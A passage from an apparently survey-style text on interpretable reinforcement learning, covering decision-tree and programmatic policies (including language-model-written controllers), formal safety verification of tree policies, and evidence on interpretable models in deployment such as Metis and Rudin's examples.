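The last two steps then repeat. The agent's behaviour can be read as a tree. With the full bounds, it tests *x*, so that test is the root. It moves right after a "yes" and down after a "no", so those moves are the leaves. The user doesn't have to fix the tree's shape, because the agent chooses when to stop testing.

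The value of ζ is hard to set because every question takes up a step. An agent that asks before each action collects the goal's reward only every other step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a ζ of zero, the optimal tree for the original grid has a return of 48.8, averaged over the four starting cells. An agent that always moves down has a return of 49.8, even though it never reaches the goal from the left column. So the designer has to reward the agent for asking by setting ζ above zero. But if ζ is 1 or more, the agent does best by asking questions forever. The one-question tree has the highest return of any tree only when ζ is between 0 and 1.

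### Why the agent rarely finds the best tree

Kohler and colleagues show that Topin and colleagues' method amounts to a known hard problem, learning a memoryless policy under partial observation. The policy must depend only on the current bounds, because an agent that could see its cell would have no reason to query its position. Observation is therefore partial, since different states can look the same to the agent. With the full bounds, all four cells look alike. The policy is memoryless because it cannot use earlier observations. An agent with a memory could work out that it is in the right column because it has just moved right, but a tree starts again from the root at every step.

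Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, even when all transitions and rewards are known. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation. With one possible question about *x* and one about *y*, the four-cell grid has nine sets of bounds and six actions, which gives 6⁹, or about 10 million, policies. A computer could check them all, but ten possible yes-or-no questions would give 59,049 sets of bounds and far too many policies to check.

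Reinforcement learning avoids checking every policy but has its own difficulties here. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is best in every state, but under partial observation a random policy may be better than any deterministic one. With ζ at 0.5, the one-question tree has a return of 73.9. An agent that chooses at random between right and down gets about 98 because it reaches the goal quickly and uses no steps on questions, but a tree with one action per leaf cannot represent that policy.

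The agent's estimates also shift as it learns. How good "down" looks with the full bounds depends on which cell the agent is probably in, which depends on what it usually does. If it usually ends up at the goal, moving down without asking earns 1 every time and looks excellent, although it would leave the agent stuck in the left column. An update for one set of bounds can therefore make the estimates for others wrong.

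Kohler and colleagues trained several algorithms on the grid, using 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1 and 100 runs for each. The most common result was a tree with no questions. At a ζ of 0.5, Q-learning produced such a tree almost every time.

They then fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried many combinations of settings, running each one ten times for a million steps. Q-learning found the optimal one-question tree in only 3% of runs. When it could see its cell, it found an optimal policy in 50% of runs, both in the ordinary grid and in the version with questions.

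These percentages include many poor settings, which is why even the easy problem has a success rate of only 50%. A careful user would not necessarily fail 97% of the time. A variant called asymmetric Q-learning does better. It uses the true cell to improve its estimates during training, but the final policy uses only the bounds. With its best settings, it found the optimal tree in all ten runs. However, a user with a new task doesn't know the optimal tree, which makes good settings harder to recognise.

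As a control, Kohler and colleagues turned a classification problem into the same kind of task. The agent has to guess the label of one of four points and can check the point's coordinates first. The next point is random regardless of the guess, so the policy no longer affects which points fall within a given set of bounds. For example, if both points with *x* above 1 are red, guessing red there is always right. The task becomes an ordinary MDP whose states are the bounds, and reinforcement learning consistently found the best tree.

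The control supports the explanation that partial observation is the main obstacle, but it also removes delayed rewards, since the agent learns at once whether its guess was right. The grid with visible cells has delayed rewards and questions, yet Q-learning succeeded far more often there. Delay alone therefore does not explain the failures, though delay and partial observation together may be worse than either alone.

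The grid is a single four-cell task built so that the best tree was known, and NP-hardness does not show that typical control tasks are hard. The Cart-Pole test from the last section provides some evidence from a larger task. Kohler and colleagues failed to reproduce Topin and colleagues' finding that iterative bounding did about as well as imitation. Over 20 runs, their best version averaged 139 out of 200, and the best version of the other algorithm they tested averaged 53. However, Topin and colleagues had not described how they limited the depth of their trees, so the new experiment may differ from theirs in a way that affected the results.

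These failures are evidence against only some ways of training on reward. SYMPOL earned the maximum reward on a longer version of Cart-Pole, and its agent doesn't have to learn when to test a feature, because every state passes through the whole tree before the agent acts.

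## Can a policy be written as a short program?

A tree policy is already a simple program, made entirely of if-else statements. A programmatic policy uses a richer language, which may include arithmetic, memory, loops and ready-made parts. Short programs can drive a simulated racing car, play several Atari games and make a simulated robot run, but there is much less evidence that people understand them.

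### What programs add to trees

Arithmetic can save many leaves, because a program can compare the heights of the ball and the paddle with a single subtraction.

Memory helps when the current state is not enough to choose an action. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a program, of a kind that Inala and colleagues developed in 2020, for a car parked tightly between two others. In one of the program's modes, the car drives forward and to the left until it is too close to the car in front. The program then switches to a mode in which the car reverses to the right, and it alternates between the two until the way out is clear. Even when its distances from the two cars are the same, the car sometimes has to drive forward and sometimes has to reverse, depending on the mode. A tree that tested only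 these distances would choose the same action in both cases.

Loops let a program repeat a series of actions. In Karel, a simple teaching language in which an agent moves around a grid and handles markers, a program can repeat "put down a marker, then move" five times. A tree whose only input is the agent's current surroundings cannot do this, because it does not store the number of repetitions completed.

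A program can also reuse parts that people already trust. In *Scheduling That Speaks*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) learn programs that schedule jobs in a factory by choosing among traditional rules. One program calculates a weighted sum of five measures, such as the share of machines that are free. If the sum is above zero, the program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. Otherwise, it uses a second sum to choose between the job with the fewest operations left and the one with the shortest next operation.

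### A neural network as a guide

The number of possible programs is enormous, and changing one symbol can ruin a good one. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a trained neural network to guide the search. They also write a sketch, which limits the form that programs can take. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network to drive, and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
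2. List short program templates that fit the sketch, and tune their constants to match the network's actions. Test the closest imitators on the track and start from the one with the highest reward.
3. Drive a lap with the current program, and add the network's action for each situation to the data, as DAgger does.
4. Among programs with a similar structure, pick the closest imitator. Repeat from step 3 until the reward stops rising.

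Verma and colleagues print one of the resulting programs, which controls a car's acceleration. It uses only two of the 29 available sensors, engine speed and position across the track:

acceleration = 3.97 × (target − *r*₀) + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

where *r*₀ is the latest engine speed, *r*₁ is the one before it, and a gap is the target minus a reading. The target is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.40 otherwise. Engineers call this a PID controller and have used such formulas for decades.

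Suppose the target is 0.40 and the last five readings are 0.34, 0.35, 0.36, 0.37 and 0.38. The three terms are 0.079, 0.002 and −0.488, for a total of about −0.41. The program calls for less acceleration even though the engine speed is below its target, because the speed is rising quickly.

The table gives the average reward per time step:

| Policy | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 118.39 | 71.23 |
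| Program | 115.32 | 54.91 |
| Program with no if-else | 115.25 | 52.81 |
| Program found without the network | 58.72 | none within 12 hours |

The program earned 3% less reward than the network on the easier track and 23% less on the harder one. Removing the if-else made little difference, so most of the program's success came from the formula. This is unsurprising for the printed program, because a car is rarely within 0.001 of the centre line. Without the sketch, the search found no program that could finish a lap.

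Verma and colleagues' programs completed four tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on all four. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the programs did better because they drove more slowly. They retrained networks with a reward that gave forward speed half as much weight. Only 17 of 45 networks learned their training track, but most of those 17 could also complete the unfamiliar tracks. So the advantage seems to have come largely from cautious driving, which a network can also learn.

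### Removing the guide

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) kept the neural guide but trained it to stay close to what a program could express. In 2021, Trivedi and colleagues dropped the guide. Their method, LEAPS, learns a map of possible Karel programs that places programs with similar behavior close together, then searches it for the program with the highest reward. Other methods use local search, which changes part of a program at random and keeps the change if the reward rises. Hu, Zhang and Baier found their scheduling programs this way, tuning the constants of each candidate separately.

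Local search discards most of what the agent experiences in each test. In 2022, Qiu and Zhu introduced π-PRL, which uses that experience to train a weighted mixture of programs by policy gradients. When training ends, it keeps the most probable program and tunes it further. As with Silva and colleagues' soft trees, replacing the mixture with a single program can ruin the policy. In *DiPRL*'s tests, the mixture scored 363 on a task where a four-legged robot crosses a maze. The extracted program scored −506, and further tuning raised this only to −224.

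DiPRL (2026) makes the mixture settle on one program during training. In its small language, a program is either a single action or "if this condition holds, take this action, else run another program". Every program is therefore a rule list, and the mixture spreads its weight over lists of different lengths. DiPRL penalises the entropy of these weights,

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

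where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, *H* is 1.03, and keeping only the most probable list discards half of the mixture. With weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, *H* is 0.11 and the loss is 2%. The penalty adjusts automatically during training, because a strong penalty at the start would settle on a list before the agent had tried the alternatives.

The table compares average rewards over three runs:

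| Task | Neural network | VIPER's tree | π-PRL | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Mountain car | −99 | −97 | −172 | −111 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Lunar landing | 283 | 164 | 257 | 260 |
| Robot maze | −657 | −997 | −224 | 220 |

DiPRL clearly improves on π-PRL in the maze, though it still earns less reward there than π-PRL's unreadable mixture. Its language has no loops or memory, so its programs lose much of what makes programs different from trees. The remaining difference is that they can do arithmetic. For example, its one-line Cart-Pole program pushes left if a weighted sum of all four measurements is above zero.

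### Language models as programmers

A language model can write a policy in an ordinary programming language such as Python, so nobody has to design a small language or a sketch. In the usual method, the model proposes a program, a simulator runs it, and the model uses the results to write a better version. These steps then repeat.

Language models are better at choosing a program's structure than its exact constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) therefore tunes the constants separately. Software replaces every number in a new program with an adjustable parameter, then makes 100 rounds of random changes and keeps those that raise the reward. The best programs go into a database, and the next prompt shows the model two of them to improve on. With the same running time, tuning raised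 the reward from 575 to 755 on a task where a cup must catch a ball on a string, and from 34 to 153 for a simulated four-legged robot walking backwards. The maximum on both tasks is 1,000.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of loop on six Atari games. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, received a list of objects with their positions, sizes and speeds, but no rules or demonstrations. It wrote a program and revised it after each episode based on how the episode went, for 20 episodes in all. In these games it also chose the constants itself.

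In one run, an early Pong program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and scored −8. The paddle repeatedly arrived late, so the model changed the target to where the ball would be five time steps later and made the paddle respond to smaller differences. In the next episode, the revised program scored +18 out of a possible 21. This took seven calls to the model and 25,312 steps of play.

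Ahmed and colleagues compared their programs with networks trained by PPO. The programs scored higher on all six games when the networks were trained for 100,000 steps. After 20 million steps, the programs still led on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby, while the networks led on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. The programs took 11.4 microseconds per decision, compared with 76.5 for the network and 1.29 seconds for a language model that chose each action itself.

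Each score is the median of the best episode scores from three runs. A high score in a single episode may be luck, and 72% of episodes scored below the best program found so far. Repeated tests of the final programs would be more convincing.

For simulated robots, Ahmed and colleagues have the model write formulas for quantities such as forward speed or the difference between the front and back legs. A random search then finds how much each quantity should affect each motor. Their half-cheetah policy earned a reward of 3,959, close to the 4,014 of Bastani and colleagues' tree with 4,879 leaves, although the set-ups may differ. A high reward did not always mean good movement, since a humanoid robot earned 473 mostly for staying upright and ended up slightly behind where it started.

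Evolutionary methods keep a population of programs instead of revising one. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o modify and combine the best of ten lunar-landing programs in each generation. After about 200 calls and a million steps, the best program averaged a reward of 143.6, compared with 214 for PPO after the same number of steps. The program succeeded (scored at least 200) in 70% of episodes, compared with 60% for PPO. But if both percentages come from ten episodes, as the scores used for selection did, they differ by only one episode. DiPRL, which doesn't use a language model, averaged 260 on an earlier version of the task.

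### Can people read the code?

The programs are short. Those by Bosio and colleagues have fewer than 35 lines, and the best one by Guo and colleagues has 59. The Pong program has fewer than 20 lines, not counting comments, and a program for Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies through gaps between pipes, has about 60.

Short code can still mislead. The Flappy Bird program tests the bird's vertical speed in four places, but in three of them the program does nothing whether the test passes or fails. A reader could easily conclude that speed matters throughout the game, when it matters only near the top of the screen. Bosio and colleagues' ball-catching program checks whether a distance is greater than −12.071, which is always true. Their program for a running robot starts with a description of its input as eight positions followed by nine velocities, but then names the fourth, fifth and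 sixth numbers "vel", although they are positions.

The half-cheetah policy is hard to interpret because of its weights. Each of its 14 formulas makes sense alone, but every motor command is a weighted sum of all 14, so there are 84 weights for the six motors.

Verma, Bosio, Guo, Ahmed and their colleagues all present their programs as interpretable, but none of their papers reports testing this with readers. Verma and colleagues say that interpretability is hard to demonstrate by experiment. DiPRL's inventors leave tests with readers to future work, and warn that readable syntax may lead people to trust a policy that nobody has checked.

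In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) tried using language models in place of human readers. One copy of GPT-4 explains a program in plain language, and another tries to rebuild the program from the explanation. A third checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon, so that the first cannot dictate the code. The score measures how closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original, using the best of five attempts.

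Researchers tested 20 computer-generated programs for a strategy game. Rebuilt versions chose the same action as the originals 94.5% of the time. Agreement fell to 86.6% when the researchers added 10 useless lines to each program, and to 73.2% when they added 23. The last figure is no better than the 73.3% agreement from picking another of the 20 programs at random.

The score therefore detects clutter, which could help developers reject bad code with little effort, but it has not been compared with human understanding. Bashir and colleagues point out that a language model may know much more about a game than a beginner, and they still consider user studies the gold standard.

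### Reading code and predicting behaviour

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) adopts Puiutta and Veith's definition of an interpretable model as one that ultimately lets people predict its behaviour. By this definition, readable code is only part of what makes a policy interpretable.

The Pong program partly meets this standard. It uses the positions of the ball and its own paddle, but not the opponent's, so a reader can predict that it would keep working if the opponent became invisible, unlike the agent that Delfosse and colleagues studied. A reader can also foresee that the program may aim beyond the wall just before a bounce, because it assumes that the ball travels in a straight line. But the code does not show why the opponent misses, so nobody could have predicted the score of +18 from the code alone.

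Memory and loops make a program's actions harder to predict. A reader can work out an ordinary tree's next action from the current state alone, but for the parking program they also need to know the current mode, which depends on what happened earlier. A program can therefore be much shorter than a tree and still take more effort to follow through an episode.

### Did the model already know the game?

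Pong is a well-known video game, and many programs that play it are available online. Ahmed and colleagues did not tell the model the rules, but they left names such as "ball" and "player" in the input, so it could probably recognise the game. PPO starts with no such knowledge. Comparing the method's 25,312 steps with PPO's 20 million therefore exaggerates how efficiently the method learns from experience, because the model may have learned much of what it needed before the first episode.

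The model's Pong program lost before it won, so the model did not simply reproduce a finished solution. The best program typically appeared around the fifth episode. Ahmed and colleagues also changed the physics of Flappy Bird in eight ways. All three of their programs lasted to the time limit without modification under four of these changes, including stronger gravity and a narrower gap. Tuning the constants worked for some of the other changes, but not for reversed gravity. These results show that the programs are robust, but not that the model could have written them for an unfamiliar game.

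Lunar landing raises the same concern, because it is a standard exercise and Guo and colleagues' most successful prompts included hints about the task. They acknowledge that performance could fall on tasks unlike those in the model's training data.

A direct test would replace the object names with meaningless labels, reverse some of the controls and repeat the experiment, then do the same with newly invented games. If the model needed far more episodes, prior knowledge would explain much of the original efficiency. Where the ideas came from matters less to someone who wants a good Pong player than to an engineer with a new machine, for which there may be no published solutions for the model to draw on.

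## What can be proved about a tree policy or program before it is used?

If a tree policy is small and the agent's environment follows a known mathematical model, a computer can sometimes prove that the agent will never enter an unsafe state. This method, called formal verification, proves that a system has a stated property for every input the proof covers. Tests cannot show this because they try only some of the possible starting states. Researchers have proved properties of tree policies for simple control tasks and for a simulated drone.

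### Checking a tree region by region

Each question in an ordinary tree compares one measurement with a threshold, so each leaf covers a box of states in which the policy takes the same action. A verifier can therefore calculate where that action leads from the whole box at once.

Suppose a tree turns a heater on if the room is at 20 °C or below, and off otherwise. Each minute, the room warms by 0.5 to 1 °C with the heater on and cools by 0.3 to 0.8 °C with it off. The temperature must stay between 18 and 22 °C.

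| Leaf | Temperature now | Temperature one minute later |
|---|---|---|
| heater on | 18 to 20 | 18.5 to 21 |
| heater off | above 20, up to 22 | above 19.2, up to 21.7 |

Both results are inside the safe interval, so a room that starts in the interval is still in it after one minute. The same argument applies to every later minute, so the two calculations cover every starting temperature in the interval for an unlimited time.

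The check fails with a stronger heater that warms the room by up to 2.5 degrees, because a room at 20 °C could reach 22.5 °C. This counterexample suggests lowering the threshold to 19 °C. The first leaf then leads to at most 21.5 °C and the second to more than 18.2 °C, so the policy is safe again.

Most tasks are harder because no such interval is obvious. The verifier then follows the set of all possible starting states step by step, splitting it wherever it crosses a threshold. With 16 leaves, one box of states could become 16 after one step and about a trillion after ten. Verification is practical only when most of those boxes are empty or redundant.

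### The first proofs for distilled trees

Bastani and colleagues reported four kinds of proof for their distilled trees, with tree sizes that count both questions and leaves:

| System | Size of tree | What they proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong, after a repair | about 31 | the paddle never misses the ball | under 5 seconds |
| Cart-Pole, moving right | 3 | the pole stays up for the first 10 steps | 1.5 seconds |
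| Cart-Pole, balancing | 3, with formulas in the leaves | the pole returns to upright from nearby states | 3.9 seconds |
| Atari Pong | 769 | small changes to the state do not change the action | under 3 seconds per state |

In simplified Pong, the ball bounces off the walls and a paddle at the bottom of the screen. Bastani and colleagues used Z3, a general-purpose solver, to search for a game in which the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and does not return there within 40 steps. If no such game exists, the ball always returns, so the tree controlling the paddle never loses.

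Z3 found a counterexample, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The researchers saw from this counterexample that the tree took a clearly bad action in one region. They added a question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses. Making the paddle slightly longer also worked. The first repair shows a practical benefit of readable policies, which is that a person can correct one region without retraining the rest.

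The Cart-Pole proofs are weaker. The proof for the first ten steps uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion. The balancing proof requires the pole to settle upright, although a policy can earn the maximum reward while the pole keeps swinging. Neither the original tree nor its network was stable in this sense, so Bastani and colleagues trained another tree to imitate a standard control method that has a stability guarantee. They then found a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its goal, like the energy of a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl. Their proof covers starting states where all four measurements are within 0.03 of zero, and it also uses an approximation of the true motion.

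Robustness is how much the measurements can change before the action does. In the heater example, a room at 20.7 °C has a robustness of 0.7 degrees. For a larger tree, the verifier calculates the distance to every leaf with a different action and takes the smallest. At five random states of Atari Pong, the robustness was between 0.5 and 2.8. The actions could still have been wrong, since a policy that always moves up is perfectly robust. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree wins, because they had no mathematical model of the game.

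### Failures that appear later

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tried to verify trees for 200 steps of Cart-Pole, where ten steps last a fifth of a second. They trained 21 new trees with VIPER, each with at most 128 leaves, and could not prove any of them safe. For 20 of the trees, they found actual starting states that led to failure.

One of these trees had a nearly perfect average reward and failed from only 12 of 100 million random starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have had about a 0.01% chance of revealing a failure. A proof covering ten steps would not have revealed one either, because the tree was provably safe for ten steps.

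When the verifier fails to prove safety, the policy may still be safe. Suppose carts start at position 0 with speeds between 0 and 1. After one step, their positions are also between 0 and 1, and the fastest carts have gone furthest. A box with separate ranges for position and speed also includes a stationary cart at position 1, which is impossible. Such extra states can cross a threshold, lead to a different action and produce a false alarm. They cannot hide a real failure, so a "safe" verdict is always a proof.

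VESPA also uses the failures for training. It traces each failure back several steps, starts half of the new training episodes from those earlier states, and then verifies the new tree. König and colleagues applied this to trees of depth seven trained with SYMPOL. On Cart-Pole, the average number of provably safe steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 when they retrained without using the failures. No tree was proved safe for 200 steps, mainly because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs. The average reward fell from 496 to 423.

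The method worked better on the mountain car, whose state has two numbers instead of four. None of the original trees was safe, but 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. Without the counterexamples, 46 runs did. The counterexamples helped, but much of the improvement came from retraining and checking again alone.

### Between one action and the next

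These proofs check the state only when the policy chooses an action, so a drone could leave its safe corridor and return between two checks. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* by calculating every state the system can pass through between actions.

One of Schilling and colleagues' tree policies balances the pole in Cart-Pole by checking only two conditions. Every 0.02 seconds, it pushes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 radians or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and otherwise pushes right. After some time, the verifier found no new states, which proved that the policy keeps the pole up forever.

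This is not guaranteed for other systems. Schilling and colleagues proved that the general problem is undecidable without a time limit, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, even when the system moves in the simplest possible way. With a time limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. In a preliminary attempt, they could not verify a harder version of Cart-Pole in which the pole starts hanging down.

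In their experience, the difficulty of verifying a tree depends less on its size than on how often the set of reachable states lies across a threshold, because each crossing splits the set. A tree that a person can read in seconds may therefore be hard to verify if it switches actions often.

### Are trees cheaper to verify than networks?

Trees have been much faster to verify than neural networks in the published comparisons, but few of those comparisons are like for like. Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, to measure the robustness of a Pong network at the same five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

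Kohler and colleagues object that such timings compare different software as well as different policies. In their own study of distilled policies, they timed verification only for neural networks. They generated 500 random queries per task, each to check whether any state in a given region leads to a given action, and found that larger networks took much longer to verify. This supports using small policies but does not show how much time a tree would save.

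For the drone, Schilling and colleagues fitted a tree with 177 questions and leaves to 500 of a network's decisions. They verified the tree for all starting states at once, in 84 seconds according to one part of the paper and 6.5 minutes according to another. Earlier researchers had verified the network itself, but they had to divide the starting states into 16 parts. Each part took 10 to 59 minutes, for a total of at least 2 hours and 40 minutes. Since the network was verified, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* goes too far in claiming that neural policies cannot be formally certified. Its argument is stronger for teams of agents, because three agents with 1,000 states each have a billion joint states.

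Jain, Cascioli and colleagues made the comparison fairer in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* by using the same overall method for tree ensembles and neural networks, with a specialised solver for each. Their ensembles of 5 to 30 trees usually performed about as well as the networks they imitated. With one exception, the ensembles were also faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude. Some took seconds to verify when the network's verification had not finished after 12 hours. But people cannot easily read an ensemble, so this is evidence only that trees are easier for computers to check.

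One advantage of networks is that they usually choose similar actions in similar states, which helps keep the reachable states close together, whereas a tree can switch actions abruptly.

A proof about a distilled tree also does not apply to the network it imitates. In one of Jain and colleagues' tests, a network could drive a robot into a wall, but the ensembles trained to copy it were safe because they happened to turn at the last step. A copy could just as easily be unsafe when the network is safe. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) avoids this problem by converting the network into an equivalent tree instead of an approximate one.

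### Verifying programs

A verifier can treat a program without loops much like a tree, because the program's if-else statements also divide the states into regions. Arithmetic can give those regions sloping borders, which the method for simplified Pong can handle because it works for any policy made of linear pieces. If the program has memory, such as the current mode of the parking program, the verifier must track that too. Programs with loops are harder to verify, because the number of repetitions may have no fixed limit.

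There is less evidence for programs than for trees. König and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Anderson and colleagues that alternates between training a neural network and a symbolic policy that a computer can verify. The method builds on shielding, in which a separate component overrides unsafe actions while the agent runs. The network can stay unreadable, but the shield must be provably safe and remain in place.

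### Making a proved controller readable

Engineers can also obtain a guarantee before building the tree. For a known model, they can compute a controller that is guaranteed to meet a requirement, but it is often a table with millions of rows. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) compresses such tables into trees. In 5 of 10 case studies, the tree needed fewer than ten questions.

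The original controller's guarantee also holds for the tree because the algorithm keeps splitting until every state in the table gets an action that the controller allowed. *dtControl 2.0* (2021) contrasts this with ordinary machine learning, where a tree generalises from examples and may get some of them wrong.

The tree can be smaller if the controller allows several actions per state. Suppose a cruise controller may accelerate, coast or brake when the car ahead is far away, may coast or brake at medium range, and must brake when it is close. Choosing "coast" for the first two ranges merges them into one leaf. Choosing "brake" everywhere would leave a single leaf that satisfies the safety requirement, but the car would stop and stay stopped, so the requirement has to include progress as well as safety.

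Exact trees can still be too large to read. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the user give up a small, fixed amount of performance, ε, for a smaller tree. In one example, a robot on a slope must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it downhill. The exact tree has 33 questions and leaves. Ignoring states that the robot never reaches and making similar simplifications reduce this to 21 without loss of performance. Allowing the probability of success to fall by at most 0.001 reduces it to five. The resulting policy is to go up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down.

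The tool can simplify trees heavily because it calculates each tree's exact performance before returning it. With an ε of 0.01, a single leaf was enough for nearly half of the benchmark problems. Even a small ε may still be too large for a system whose failures are dangerous. If the best controller fails once in 10,000 attempts, an ε of 0.001 permits up to 11 failures in the same number of attempts. The guarantee also applies only from the chosen starting state, so a robot that starts elsewhere may follow an unchecked branch.

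### What a proof leaves out

A proof about a policy applies only where the environment behaves as the proof's model assumes. The heater proof no longer applies if someone opens a window and the room cools by three degrees in a minute. The Pong proof covers a simplified game without friction and assumes that the ball's vertical speed never gets too low.

The proof also covers only the property as written. In Bastani and colleagues' first Cart-Pole proof, the property limits how far the pole may lean but not where the cart may go, so a policy could satisfy it even if the cart ran off the end of a track. König and colleagues limit both. Kohler and colleagues consider it an open problem to write a set of queries that covers every risk.

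Harder tasks usually need larger trees and more measurements, and both make verification slower. Bastani and colleagues report no proof about their half-cheetah tree, which has thousands of leaves.

These proofs assume the measurements are exact, though a verifier can allow for errors of a known size. If the thermometer in the first heater example may be wrong by half a degree, the heater may be on at up to 20.5 °C or off at any temperature above 19.5 °C. The next temperature is still between 18.5 and 21.7 °C, so the policy remains safe. But developers usually don't know how large the errors can be when a neural network finds objects in camera images.

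## What do interpretable models and policies contribute to safe deployment?

A safety proof needs a mathematical model of the environment, and most deployed systems don't have one. For those systems, a readable model makes deployment safer only if people use it to find and correct mistakes. There are documented cases of people doing this, and of harm where they could not, but few researchers have measured the benefit.

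### What readers have found

Rudin's main example of checking a model against expert knowledge is a project she worked on to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. The records were messy and included free-text trouble tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. With the data held fixed, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Rudin reports that interpreting the models and then reprocessing the data improved predictions significantly, and that the most accurate models were sparse. These findings come from her own account of the project rather than a controlled comparison.

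Another of Rudin's examples is less convincing. A neural network for reading X-rays relied on the word "portable" in the image, which identifies the type of machine, not the patient's condition. Rudin argues that an interpretable model would have made this obvious, but the network's developers, Zech and colleagues, noticed the problem without one.

The best measurements of what interpretable models contribute to deployment come from computer networks. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) introduced Metis, a tool that distils neural controllers into decision trees. One of these controllers, Pensieve, chooses the quality at which a video player downloads the next few seconds of a video. The top of its tree split cases by the quality of the previous few seconds, which existing methods did not do. The researchers therefore connected this input directly to the neural network's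 output layer. This change raised viewing quality on test data by an average of 5.1% and reduced the time needed to train to the same standard by 23 hours.

Metis also helped to repair a fault in Pensieve, which has six quality settings but almost never used two of the middle ones. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, Pensieve should always have chosen the 2,850 setting, but it did so only 0.4% of the time and otherwise alternated between 1,850 and 4,300. The researchers repeated the examples with the neglected settings until each made up about 1% of the training data, then fitted a new tree, which beat the original network by about 1% on average.

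The measured benefit comes mainly from the speed of fitting a new tree, which takes less than 40 seconds, whereas retraining the network takes hours or days. Reading the tree contributed little. Counting the chosen settings was enough to reveal the fault, which other researchers had already reported, and the repair changed the training data rather than a particular branch. The trees also had up to 1,000 leaves before pruning. Bastani and colleagues' repair of simplified Pong is a better example of correcting a branch, because they changed the tree itself.

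Interpretable models can help people trace failures, but in the best-known real case the model was secret and nobody could trace its failure. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air-quality index with an outside company's model. The model rated the air as good for outdoor activities when other models rated it dangerously bad and people were finding ash on their cars. Rudin says the public will never learn why. A published rule list would have let outsiders find the rule responsible, though perhaps not before anyone was harmed.

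Mistyped inputs have also had serious consequences. According to Rudin, Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. With a short public model, there would be fewer entries to check, and people could see whether an error matters. Under the Broward County rule list, recording three prior offences as four changes the prediction for a 40-year-old from "no arrest" to "arrest", while recording six as eight changes nothing. A defendant could use the list to show this at a hearing. Rudin supports her argument with a calculation of how often long forms contain errors, not with a test of shorter forms in courts.

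A judge could also see what an interpretable model leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges are supposed to take that into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

### Use outside the laboratory

Doctors already use interpretable models. Rudin notes that physicians have developed hundreds of scoring systems, which add or subtract points for a few facts about a patient and use the total to indicate risk. These systems are neither trees nor rule lists, and experts designed many of them by hand. They show that hospitals will use a model small enough to work out on paper, but they don't show that replacing these systems with optimal trees would make patients safer.

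There is much more research on tree policies than evidence of their use. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* lists 27 papers on them up to 2024; 17 distil a tree from another policy and 10 learn one directly. Tree policies suit heating and cooling because the inputs are already meaningful quantities such as temperatures. *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (2024) uses a building's past records to learn a model of how it responds to different settings. An optimiser then finds a good setting for each of many sampled situations, and CART fits a tree to the results. Engineers can read and verify the tree, but errors in the building model can still lead to bad settings.

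*Experimental analysis of data-driven control for a building heating system* (2015) tested a learned policy in a real climate-control system. The policy was not a tree, so the researchers drew it as a map showing where it switched the system on (black) or off (white). They could then see how it would respond to different weather forecasts without waiting for that weather. However, their performance figures came from a simulation, and they assessed the real system only qualitatively.

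The Metis researchers tested their trees on their own equipment, using recorded network conditions, and called for trials in production. The trees performed less than 2% worse than the neural networks and ran much faster. In a system that schedules data-centre traffic, the neural network took 62 milliseconds per decision, so short transfers finished before it could act on them. The tree took about 2 milliseconds. On a typical connection, the neural version of a video player added 9.36 seconds to page load time, while the tree version added 0.06 seconds. Companies may adopt trees for these gains even if they don't intend to interpret them.

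### Rudin's proposed rule for high-stakes decisions

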